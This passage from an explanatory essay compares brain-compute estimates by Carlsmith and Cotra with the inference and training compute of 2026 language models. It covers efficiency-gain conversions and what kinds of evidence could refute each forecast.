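At 50 tokens per second, one copy uses less compute than the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Running about 300 copies at once would use 1e15 FLOP/s, so the comparison also depends on whether the forecaster counts one copy or many.

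Text speed can also mislead, because models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. A fairer comparison would divide the tokens a model needs for a task by the time a person takes. If a model needs 100,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, it has to generate 28 tokens per second to match the person's speed, which requires 1.8e12 FLOP/s.

The same gap appears at the scale of the whole industry, where Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be counted as billions of readers or millions of brains, depending on the conversion. Epoch AI estimated that all of these chips together could produce about 20 billion tokens per second with this model while reading eight input tokens for each output token. That output would supply nearly 7 billion streams of text at three tokens per second. Processing all 180 billion input and output tokens each second would take 1.2e22 FLOP/s, which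 equals only 12 million brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each.

A language model can also serve as the modelled part in the functional method. If Kimi K2.6 at 50 tokens per second did 1% of the brain's work, the whole brain would need 3.2e14 FLOP/s. At 0.1%, it would need 3.2e15. The estimate would reach the top of Carlsmith's range if the model did about 0.003% of the brain's work. The first two estimates are close to 1e15, but nobody knows what share of the brain a language model replaces, just as Carlsmith didn't know the share for an image classifier.

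### Training a 2026 model

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and second author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimate their compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, also reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

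By contrast, Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Six years of 5-fold growth from GPT-3 would give 5e27 FLOP, at least 50 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. From GPT-3 to those models, physical compute grew by at most 2.6-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.8-fold implied by Cotra's forecast. Faster algorithmic progress therefore has to account for even more of the early arrival of capabilities.

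Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used 1e27 FLOP. Instead, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, partly because OpenAI was short of chips and partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to improve performance.

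Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms, so the 1e26 figure needs converting before it can be compared with them. The result depends heavily on the annual efficiency gain, which compounds over six years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over six years | 1e26 FLOP in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 4.8 | 5e26 |
| 3× | 730 | 7e28 |
| 6× | 47,000 | 5e30 |
| 9× | 530,000 | 5e31 |

Without a conversion, 1e26 is 100 times the simple count of a human lifetime's computation. Converted at 3-fold progress, it exceeds the 1e28 median of Cotra's adjusted lifetime estimate. At 6-fold progress it reaches half of her short-horizon median of 1e31, and at 9-fold it exceeds that median. Her medium-horizon median of 3e34 and long-horizon median of 1e38 are far above all four rows. So whether a 2026 model has reached the compute that Cotra thought necessary for short horizons depends on an efficiency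 rate that researchers can't estimate to within a factor of two.

Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, but reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index developed by Epoch AI.

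| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Even if forecasters knew exactly what loss a brain-sized model would reach, they would not know how capable it would be after the rest of its training.

### What these comparisons can refute

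A system that did everything a human brain does with less than 1e15 FLOP/s would confirm Carlsmith's view that 1e15 is enough and show that it is not the minimum. Kimi K2.6 uses far less. Its success at tasks with text and code counts against the view that those tasks need 1e15 FLOP/s, but it isn't direct evidence of how much compute is needed for the brain's other work, such as controlling a body or learning a new skill from a few examples.

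Failure is harder to interpret. If a data centre runs at 1e21 FLOP/s and its software still can't do something a child can, the right program may not exist yet. Carlsmith's claim is conditional on having that program, so unsuccessful systems can't refute it. Evidence against it would have to be biological, such as proof that neurons must do much more computation than he allows to produce human behaviour.

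Training estimates are easier to test because they predict what developers can achieve with known methods. Training Grok 4 took 500 times the simple lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP, and the model did not cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A lifetime's worth of compute is therefore not enough with just any reasonable method, although it might be with a more brain-like one. Cotra anticipated this when she raised the figure a thousandfold.

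Early success could refute the higher estimates. If a model trained with 1e26 FLOP in 2026 were transformative, it would refute the evolutionary estimate of 1e41 FLOP as a requirement. Even at 60-fold annual progress, the fastest rate cited in *The Closing Window*, the model's training compute would be equivalent to only 5e36 FLOP in 2020. The same result would be weaker evidence against the short-horizon estimate, because 9-fold annual progress is enough to close the gap between 1e26 FLOP and that estimate.

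Success at long tasks does not refute the short-horizon estimate. Astral Codex Ten argues that a horizon of seconds must be too short because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR's tests measure what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon measures how much experience each training data point requires. A model trained mostly by predicting the next token can complete an hour-long task, and if it does, short training horizons have taken it further than one would expect from Cotra's argument for long ones.
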